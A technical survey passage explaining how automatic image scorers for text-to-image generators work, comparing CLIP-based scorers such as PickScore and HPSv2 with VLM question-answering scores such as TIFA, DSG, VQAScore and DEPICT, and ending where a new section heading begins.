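# From CLIP-based image scorers to vision-language reward models

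## How automatic image scorers work and what they are used for

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt yields a different picture on every run, and some pictures follow the prompt much better than others. People can judge which ones do, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer may need millions of judgments. An image scorer is a model that makes these judgments automatically. It takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score, or it takes two images and returns a preference.

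Until about 2024, most image scorers were based on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that measures how well an image and a caption match. Many scorers since then have instead used vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. Some papers also call CLIP a VLM, but this report does not, because CLIP cannot write an answer.

### Three jobs

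The oldest use of automatic image scorers is comparing image generators. A developer runs two generators on the same list of prompts, scores every image and compares the averages. An earlier standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones and ignores the prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared nine generators on 100 photo captions. FID ranked them in nearly the opposite order from human judges (a correlation of −0.900), while PickScore, the paper's own CLIP-based scorer, ranked them in nearly the same order (0.917).

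Scorers are also used for best-of-n selection, in which a generator produces n images for one prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Scores can be used to filter a dataset in a similar way. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) kept only the photographs whose automatic aesthetic scores were in the top tenth of their category.

The third use of scorers is to supply the reward in training, where the developer adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the usual objective as the expected score of the generated images minus a penalty for drifting away from the original generator, weighted by a constant β. The penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the generator near the images it could already make.

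One experiment covers all three uses. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts asking for particular objects, counts, colours and positions. A single image was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, which rose to 68.0% after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The alternative was to draw 16 images from the original generator and have a scorer choose one. This reached 47.2% with CLIPScore, the simplest CLIP-based scorer, and 58.8% with a VLM of 8 billion parameters. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so most of the shortfall against reinforcement learning came from the scorers rather than the generator.

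"Correct" in these figures means that two automatic judges passed the image. Bhatnagar also had people label a subset, and by their labels the trained generator was 5.5 points ahead of best-of-16 with the VLM. Its lead was 10.8 points under a judge built on an object detector, which resembles the reward used in training. Under a VLM judge, which resembles the scorer that chose the best-of-16 images, it was half a point behind. Similar scorers tend to share mistakes, so results from a single scorer are suspect when a similar one was used to train the generator or select the images.

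### CLIP and CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two separate networks, neither of which has access to the other's input. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In the version that CLIPScore uses, the image encoder cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and each encoder outputs a single vector of 512 numbers.

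Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones:

1. Take a batch of N images and their N captions, and compute all the vectors.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
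3. For each image, turn its N similarities into probabilities and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability on the true caption. Do the same for each caption over the N images, and average.

The loss pulls the N true pairs together and pushes the N² − N false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image is compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. They had first tried to make a model predict the caption word by word, but it learned far too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to whole images.

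Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the trained model into a scorer with one line of arithmetic. For an image vector v and a caption vector c,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between an image and a text by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and found that values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor is a convenience that stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 is therefore a good match, though it may look low. They designed the measure to grade captions for a given photograph, but image-generation researchers use it to grade images for a given prompt.

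### How a VLM takes in an image

A VLM also has an image encoder, often a close relative of CLIP's. LLaVA, the open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, uses CLIP's own encoder. The more recent Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, another encoder of the CLIP type, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). While CLIP condenses the image into one vector, Qwen3-VL keeps the features of the separate patches, merges each 2 by 2 block into one "visual token", and feeds the sequence to a language model as if the tokens were words. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 visual tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025).

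The prompt goes into the same sequence as the picture, so the language model can relate any word of the prompt to any region of the picture while it computes its answer. CLIP, by contrast, encodes the picture without using the prompt. The language model generates its answer as text, one token at a time.

There are several ways to get a numerical score from a VLM. The simplest is to ask for a rating and read it from the reply. Another is to use the answer probability. Su and colleagues ask the model "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and use the probability it gives to "Yes" as the score. This is more fine-grained than a written yes or no. A third way is to add a score head, a small network that maps the VLM's internal features to a single number. The score head has to be trained on examples, which are nearly always human preferences.

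### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair consists of two images for one prompt and a human judgment of which is better. People can choose between two images without having to agree on what a score of 7 out of 10 means. Kirstain and colleagues collected their pairs through a web application. A user writes a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie, and a new image then replaces the rejected one. Their training set held 583,747 examples.

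Preference accuracy is the share of held-out image pairs on which a scorer gives the higher score to the image that people picked. Without ties, random guessing gets 50%. Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties and gave half a point when either the user or the scorer, but not both, declared one. Under this rule, random guessing earned 56.8% on their test set, and people who had not written the prompts reached only 68.0%. An accuracy of 65% may be good or poor depending on the test, and two accuracies are comparable only when they come from the same pairs under the same rule.

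To train on the pairs, most developers use the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first image is preferred:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Suppose a scorer gives one image 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first image is P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the image the person chose. If the person chose the first image, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the person chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order with a gradient more than twice as large as in the first case.

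The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a raw score from such a model has no absolute meaning, and scores from different scorers are not on a common scale. The loss also never compares images made for different prompts. This matters little when two generators are tested on the same prompts, because any constant the scorer adds for a given prompt cancels out. It would matter a good deal when filtering a mixed collection with a fixed threshold.

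The loss works equally well for a fine-tuned CLIP and for a VLM with a score head. PickScore uses a version that allows for ties. The two kinds of scorer differ in how they take in the image and the prompt.

### What gets lost between two vectors

CLIP-based scorers are weak on word order, relations and counts, largely because of what contrastive training rewards. A model can usually pick the true caption out of thousands by detecting, say, a horse and some grass, so it is penalized very little in training if it never learns to tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of the captions in standard matching tests and found that performance hardly dropped. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, showed that the most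 the contrastive objective can reward a model for linking attributes to the right objects shrinks as the share of wrong captions that use the same words as the true one falls. Among random web captions, that share is close to zero. Lo also proved that vector length is not the obstacle. Counting is hard to learn because of the captions themselves. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that annotators give exact numbers for small groups and otherwise write "several" or "group of".

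CLIP's image vectors do contain some information about structure. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear classifier on the image vectors alone, and it named the colour of a given object in scenes of plain shapes with 96% accuracy. On the same kind of scene, the cosine between image and caption did not make use of this information, and picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. The evidence on left and right is mixed. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten CLIP-type encoders. In clean photographs of two objects, the relation could be recovered from the image vector, though for nine of the ten encoders a search through a million captions found none that could be used to detect it. In controlled composites, where only the arrangement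 changed, the step that condenses the patches into one vector had mostly discarded which object was on which side. The patches, which a VLM passes to its language model, still held this information.

### Four answers, five points of difference

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of scorer for an image generated from a prompt such as "three red apples to the left of a blue bowl".

A CLIP-based scorer compares a vector for the image with a vector for the prompt. Developers often fine-tune it on people's preferences between pairs of images, as with PickScore and HPSv2, so that the score reflects what people like as well as what the prompt asks for.

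Question-answering scorers break the prompt into parts and ask a general-purpose VLM about each one. For a prompt about apples and a bowl, they might ask whether there are apples, how many there are, whether they are red, whether the bowl is blue, and whether the apples are to its left. The score comes from the answers, and a wrong answer shows which part of the prompt the image doesn't match. TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph work this way. VQAScore instead asks a single question about the whole prompt and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Neither approach needs preference data.

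The third type of VLM reward model learns directly from preferences. To build HPSv3, for example, Ma and colleagues added a score head to a VLM from the Qwen family and trained it on 1.17 million human comparisons. It returns one number for the apples, without an explanation.

The last proposal is a single VLM that can score single images, compare pairs, and write out its reasons. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes UnifiedReward, the best-known family, as a fine-tuned model that analyses the image and outputs a score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes models that produce structured reasoning before the verdict as the newest branch of the shift away from CLIP.

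The proposed scorers differ in five ways: how often they agree with human preferences, how well they check an image against its prompt, how they behave when a generator trains against them, how well they resist misleading images, and how much computation they need. The first two are separate abilities. Su and colleagues found that preference training made a VLM agree with people more often but made it worse at checking images against prompts. A generator that trains against a scorer can learn to produce images that score well and look bad, a failure known as overoptimization or reward hacking. Misleading images raise the score by a trick, such as words written into the scene. CLIP needs one pass through each of two fairly small encoders, while a VLM runs hundreds of visual tokens through a language model with billions of parameters, and during training it repeats this for every image the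 generator makes.

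## The case for scorers built on CLIP

Developers built most image scorers from 2022 to 2024 on CLIP or a close relative, for practical reasons. CLIP's encoders are small, so scoring is fast and takes little compute. Anyone can download the finished scorer, and it gives the same image and prompt the same score every time, so researchers can reproduce published scores.

The score is also differentiable, so a computer can work out how to change each pixel to raise it, and a developer can pass this signal back into the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way in *ImageReward*, and human judges preferred the tuned version to the original in 58.8% of comparisons. This is harder with a VLM that writes out its verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that the written answer consists of discrete tokens, which often makes passing gradients through it impractical.

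The best argument for CLIP is how much it gains from a modest amount of preference data. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large open version of the model. On their test, CLIP-H scored 60.8% before fine-tuning, only four points above random guessing, and 70.5% after it, higher than the human judges. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. When the resulting scorer, PickScore, and the original CLIP-H each picked one image out of 100, people preferred PickScore's choice 71.3% of the time.

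### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The simplest scorer of the period ignores the prompt, so an attractive picture of a cat gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a cat or a dog. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image vector, to predict how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The first version learned from 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. The second added many more ratings of AI-generated images, along with ratings of logos and of photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. Deeper networks had slightly lower error, but Schuhmann kept the linear model because its ranking looked better to the team.

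The predictor's main job was filtering training data. A threshold of 5 left 600 million images from the web collection LAION-5B, and the first Stable Diffusion was trained on them. A threshold of 6.5 left 625,000. At that scale, the raters' tastes matter a lot. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks and found that it gave the highest ratings to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. The paper traced this to the ratings used to train the predictor, which came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

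### Scorers trained on choices

The other scorers learn from comparisons between images for the same prompt, and all of them use the prompt.

The first Human Preference Score (HPS) was trained on choices that people had already made for their own purposes. On the Stable Diffusion Discord server, users typed a prompt, usually received four images, and sent their favourite back for refinement. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extracted these choices from the chat log and used them to fine-tune CLIP, moving the prompt's vector closer to the chosen image's vector and away from the others. The score is 100 times the cosine similarity between the prompt and image vectors. On held-out prompts, HPS picked the image the user had chosen 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing, 32.9% for the original CLIP, and 42.0% for other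 people. The aesthetic predictor, which has no access to the prompt, reached 31.4%, close to the original CLIP, so users' choices depended a good deal on how the images looked.

PickScore uses the same architecture, trained on data from the Pick-a-Pic web application. Its loss gives less weight to examples whose prompt appears often. This weighting matters because, by a later count, prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 34.9% of the examples but only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, which also compares each prompt with the images of other prompts in the batch, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. The dataset records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these records to fit separate preferences for 631 people.

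To train ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators who rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the four to nine images made for that prompt. The model is built on BLIP, a relative of CLIP whose text encoder can attend to the image while it processes the words. A small network on top turns the combined features into one score, and the model is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. ImageReward agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of test pairs, against 54.8% for CLIPScore, while two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. A version built on CLIP reached 63.0% with the same number of training prompts, so most of the gain came from the preference data and a smaller part from BLIP's mixing of text and image.

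In *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2, 2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues tried to fix two problems they saw in earlier datasets, which contained almost only Stable Diffusion images and used prompts full of style words. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts, name the artist Greg Rutkowski. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences, gathered images from several kinds of generator along with real photographs, and paid annotators to rank them. Fine-tuning CLIP-H on the resulting dataset raised its accuracy on their test set from 65.1% to 83.3%, compared with 79.8% for PickScore.

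HPSv2's 83.3% accuracy is somewhat inflated because the team chose its training settings by accuracy on the same test set. Many of the test pairs are also easy to judge. Two annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing an image from GLIDE, an early generator, with one from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 got 65.7%, barely above the ImageReward model.

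Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced the last of these scorers, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They argued that one number cannot represent everything people look at in an image. Their annotators rated every image on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall quality, and MPS returns a separate score for each. It keeps all of CLIP's patch and word features and lets the patches attend to the words. A mask hides words that are irrelevant to the dimension being scored. It keeps words related to "light", "colour" and "clarity" for aesthetics, and words related to "quantity" and "position" for the match with the prompt. The mask helps most on detail, where it raises accuracy from 58.8% to 85.2%.

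Zhang and colleagues' figures also show that earlier preference training made CLIP worse at judging which image matches the prompt better. The untuned CLIP agreed with people 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.9% for PickScore and 73.9% for HPSv2. Kirstain and colleagues had also noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that matched the prompt better. MPS recovered the lost accuracy, reaching 83.9%, but on its own dataset. On HPSv2's test set it led HPSv2 by only 0.2 points.

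| Scorer | Starts from | Human judgments | Images | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor, version 2 (2022) | CLIP, image vector only | Ratings of about 176,000 AI images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs | AI images, logos, photographs | Online raters |
| HPS (2023) | CLIP | 25,205 choices among 98,807 images | Stable Diffusion | Discord users |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | DiffusionDB | Hired annotators |
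| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | 583,747 training examples | Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Web-application users |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP-H | 798,090 choices | Nine generators and real photographs | 57 contractors |
| MPS (2024) | CLIP-H | 918,315 pairs, each judged on four points | Nine generators, including Stable Diffusion XL | 198 crowdworkers |

### Is the training objective at fault?

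By 2025 image generators had improved, and developers complained that CLIP-based scorers pushed the generators towards plain, sparse pictures. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept the complaint but blame the scorers' training objective. If they are right, developers can keep CLIP and train it on a different objective.

Their argument starts from the fact that a picture holds more information than its prompt. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and everything else, I(v|t), such as texture, lighting and background. They then approximate the CLIP score as

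CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)) ).

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and an image expresses all of them. If the image has 5 further units, the score is 4 / √(4 × 9) ≈ 0.67. If it has 12, the score is 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. The second image follows the prompt just as faithfully but scores lower because it contains more information. Ba and colleagues assert this formula as an approximation without deriving it from the way CLIP computes a cosine, so their argument depends on their measurements.

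One experiment used six generators to make images from 800 short prompts and from versions of those prompts that a language model had enriched with detail. For all six generators, the enriched images got a lower CLIP score but a higher score from the aesthetic predictor. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward also scored the enriched images lower, but the size of the drop varied greatly. The CLIP score fell by up to 0.029, almost as much as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring generators on the short prompts. The HPSv2 score fell by 0.001 for five of the six generators, against a gap of 0.012. Preference training seems to have already removed most of CLIP's tendency to score enriched images lower.

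Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a reason why it might. They averaged the text vectors of many prompts and called the direction of that average V. Any prompt vector then splits into a part along V, common to all prompts, and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder gives a score term that depends on what the prompt asks for, and the part along V gives a term that depends mostly on the picture. In PickScore, images with a high V term had rich detail and orderly layouts, while those with a low one were dull and had large blank spaces. In the original CLIP, images with a high V term had no clear pattern. Fine-tuned scorers thus reward detail in a way that the formula of Ba and colleagues leaves out.

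Ba and colleagues propose two new scores, both trained from CLIP-H. The image-contained-text (ICT) score measures how much of the prompt the image expresses, and it has a ceiling. Its training labels use the rule

C = min( CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1 ),

where θ is a threshold. With θ at 0.30, a cosine of 0.24 gives 0.8, and cosines of 0.30 and 0.36 both give 1, so extra detail can no longer cost an image anything once the prompt is covered. The second score, called HP for high preference, uses the image alone. It learns to rank a better image above a worse one by at least a fixed margin. The final reward is the product of the two, so an image has to do well on both.

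Each training example in Ba and colleagues' data combines a rejected and a preferred image from Pick-a-Pic with a third image, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an enriched version of the prompt. They set the third image's ICT label to 1 and ranked it above the other two without asking people to compare the three.

The combined score averaged 88.8% accuracy, against 79.0% for PickScore. All of the lead comes from the third images, which it ranked first every time. On the pairs that people had judged, it got 66.4% and PickScore got 74.8%. Since every third image came from one modern generator, a scorer could rank them all first by recognising that generator's style, without understanding detail. Training gives better evidence. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo against the combined score, and ten annotators preferred the result to the original in 67.3% of comparisons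 and to a version tuned against PickScore in 71.4%. They preferred a version tuned against the image-only score to the original in 70.9% of comparisons, and one tuned against the ICT score alone in 56.2%, so most of the improvement that people noticed was in how the pictures looked.

### What the position concedes

A change of objective leaves three limits in place, and people who build on CLIP admit them.

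CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) altered captions averaging 150 words for 22,000 images and compared CLIP's scores before and after. In 43% of cases, the alteration fell beyond the limit and did not change the score. Liu, Du and colleagues worked around the limit by splitting a long prompt into sentences, scoring the image against each, and averaging the scores. But the encoder processes each sentence separately, so a phrase such as "beside it" loses the object it refers to.

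Image resolution is the next problem. Wu, Sun and colleagues shrank the longer side of every image to 224 pixels for HPS. This leaves a 1,024 × 1,024 image with less than 5% of its pixels and reduces a face 100 pixels wide to 22, too small to show whether the eyes are right. In the HPSv2 paper, Wu, Hao and colleagues said they had not studied resolution and warned that it would matter more as generated images grew.

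The training images are also dated. HPSv2 learned from the images of four generators, the newest being Stable Diffusion 2.0, and even MPS includes nothing newer than the generation of Stable Diffusion XL. Scorers trained to tell malformed pictures from decent ones have had little training in choosing between two good ones. New preference data could fix that without a new architecture, but HPSv3 (Ma et al., 2025), the next scorer in the HPS line, used new data and replaced CLIP with a VLM. Some developers still train generators against PickScore and HPSv2.1, though, as in *DualHeads* (2026).

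## The case for asking questions about the image

Many researchers think the best way to tell whether a picture follows its prompt is to ask a model what the picture shows. Unlike CLIP, an answering model can check the picture for each thing the prompt mentions. The first answering models were small networks for visual question answering, but developers now mostly use general-purpose VLMs. The method needs no preference data, so a developer can swap in a newer answering model without changing anything else.

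### Splitting the prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 lists the elements of a prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases), assigns each to one of 12 categories, such as counting or colour, and writes two questions about it. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the first question is "Are there three dogs?", with "yes" as the expected answer, and the second is "How many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. Another language model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question where its answer differs from GPT-3's. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining questions found fault with 7. The answering model then answers the questions about the image, and the TIFA score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

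Hu and colleagues had annotators rate 800 images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. They measured agreement with these ratings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. Because each TIFA question has a category, a developer can also see which kinds of request fail. Stable Diffusion did well on colours and materials and badly on shapes, counts and spatial relations.

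Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found two faults in this approach. Some questions overlap: "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" check the same thing, so the motorcycle counts twice. The answers can also contradict each other, as when a model answers that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Their method, DSG for short, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of meaning inspired it. A language model carries out three steps:

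1. It splits the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, and writes each as a tuple: (motorcycle) for an object, (motorcycle, blue) for an attribute, and a triple for a relation between two objects.
2. It turns each tuple into a yes-or-no question.
3. It records which questions depend on others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", and if the answer to the second is "no", the answering model never gets the first.

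On 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about only one fact, against 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were free of duplication, against 65.4%. How much the better questions helped depended on the model answering them. With Google's PaLI, the correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for DSG's questions and 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP, TIFA's questions did slightly better, at 0.46 against 0.44.

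### One question about the whole prompt

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, argued against splitting the prompt. Their VQAScore inserts the whole prompt into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

One of their reasons is that the parts of a complicated sentence do not make sense on their own. For a prompt in which one person talks angrily on the phone while another sits happily, DSG produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which does not identify either person. Their other reason is that a written "yes" does not show how confident the model is. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG-generated questions whose correct answer was "no".

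Lin and colleagues also trained their own answering model, CLIP-FlanT5. In most VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question and each token is influenced only by the tokens before it, so the model processes the picture the same way whatever the question is. In CLIP-FlanT5, the picture and the question influence each other before the model answers.

### One prompt scored both ways

DSG splits the prompt "three apples and a blue bowl" into (apples), (apples, three), (bowl) and (bowl, blue), and asks one question about each. Image A shows four apples and a blue bowl, and image B shows three apples and a blue plate. The probabilities of "yes" in the table are invented for illustration. DSG uses the more likely answer to each question, and in this example a skipped question counts as a failure.

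| Question | Depends on | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | none | 0.98, yes | 0.98, yes |
| 2. Are there three apples? | 1 | 0.20, no | 0.90, yes |
| 3. Is there a bowl? | none | 0.98, yes | 0.15, no |
| 4. Is the bowl blue? | 3 | 0.96, yes | skipped |
| DSG score | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| VQAScore, from one question about the whole prompt | | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The dependency changes the result for image B. The plate is blue, so a model that was asked question 4 might well answer "yes", and B would then score 0.75, the same as A. DSG's answers also show that A has the wrong number of apples, whereas a VQAScore of 0.35 shows only that something is probably wrong.

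### The results of 2024

Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground, a set of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer gets credit for an example only if it matches both captions to their images and both images to their captions. Random guessing gets 16.7%. CLIPScore got 7.8%, VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 got 46.0%, and people got 85.5%. With CLIP-FlanT5, TIFA and DSG got 16.0% and 9.8%, so a stronger answering model does not explain the improvement. On the human ratings from the TIFA paper, VQAScore ordered 71.2% of pairs the way people did, and CLIPScore ordered 54.1% that way.

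The same team built GenAI-Bench because they thought the prompts in existing benchmarks were too simple. The full version, described in *GenAI-Bench* (2024), has 1,600 prompts from professional designers, each tagged with all the skills it requires. The basic skills are scenes, attributes and relations. The advanced ones are counting, comparison, negation, statements about every object, and telling apart several objects of the same kind. About half the prompts need at least one advanced skill. Annotators gave 38,400 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well images and videos from ten generators matched the prompts. DALL-E 3, the best of the ten, averaged 4.3 on basic prompts and 3.4 on advanced ones.

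VQAScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with these ratings for images, compared with 0.35 for PickScore, 0.29 for DSG and 0.16 for CLIPScore. In a second study, DALL-E 3 made nine images for each of 800 prompts, and each scorer picked one image per prompt. A random pick had an average human rating of 4.03. CLIPScore's picks averaged 4.01, PickScore's 4.09, DSG's 4.12 and VQAScore's 4.25. Picking by the human ratings would have given 4.61, so VQAScore got a little over a third of the possible gain over random picking.

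### How GenEval drifted, and Soft-TIFA

Since 2023, developers have often reported results on GenEval, which does not use questions. Its 553 prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and GenEval works out their positions from the coordinates of their bounding boxes. When GenEval came out, its judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

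In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on the images that eight generators made for GenEval's prompts. The automatic score was close to the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8 against 42.5), but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025 (75.4 against 93.1). Papers usually report gains of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark. GenEval's detector had learned from ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it, and it failed to recognise a table drawn by a newer generator. The error also hid how easy the benchmark had become. When a language model expanded the prompts before the images were generated, all four of the newest generators scored at least 94.8 by human judgment. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) treats GenEval as a legacy benchmark, partly because GenEval's rankings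 can differ a lot from rankings by human preference.

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from templates. Each prompt contains 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. By human judgment, the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of the prompts.

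Kamath and colleagues score it with Soft-TIFA. Like TIFA, Soft-TIFA asks a separate question about each part of the prompt, but it generates the questions from templates so that no atom is missed. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability that the answering model gives to the expected answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean estimates whether the whole prompt is. Image A's probabilities are 0.98, 0.20, 0.98 and 0.96, so its arithmetic mean is 0.78 and its geometric mean is 0.66. If the model were nearly certain that the count was wrong, and the 0.20 dropped to 0.01, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.73, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.31.

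Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL as the answering model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. VQAScore's agreement with people also drifted as generators changed. With each of three successive Qwen models, it was high on generators older than the answering model and lower on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, though the researchers warn that it could drift in the same way over a longer period.

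### Which score agrees best with people now

GenEval 2 suits Soft-TIFA because its prompts are lists of parts and contain no negations. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared the question-based scores on more varied prompts, using Qwen3.5-27B as the answering model for all of them. The first three columns of figures give the Spearman correlation with human ratings of how well images match their prompts. RichHF-18K is another collection of such ratings, and TIFA160 is the one from the TIFA paper. The last column gives accuracy at choosing the right one of four captions for a photograph, where some captions describe what is absent. Random guessing would get 25%.

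| Score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Captions with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic mean) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

Soft-TIFA did so badly on negation because it always expects "yes". Suppose the prompt is "a blue bowl with no apples" and one of the questions is "Are there apples?" For a correct picture the probability of "yes" might be 0.02, and Soft-TIFA would give the picture 0.02 for getting it right. DEPICT has the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scores the probability that the answers agree:

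agreement = p(yes | image) × p(yes | prompt) + p(no | image) × p(no | prompt).

If the prompt alone also gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, the agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96. Questions that the prompt does not settle get little weight. The final score is the average of this result and VQAScore.

DEPICT therefore agrees best with human ratings among the question-based scores, but its lead over the next best is small and statistically significant only on GenAI-Bench. The choice of answering model often matters more. When Ramos and colleagues replaced CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B, VQAScore rose from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.483 to 0.607 on RichHF-18K, though it fell from 0.695 to 0.658 on TIFA160. *DynEval* (2026), a scorer built on Qwen3-VL-4B and fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.802 on TIFA160, ahead of DEPICT even when DEPICT used the much larger model. When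 both used Qwen3-VL-4B, DEPICT led on GenAI-Bench and RichHF-18K.

### Bad questions

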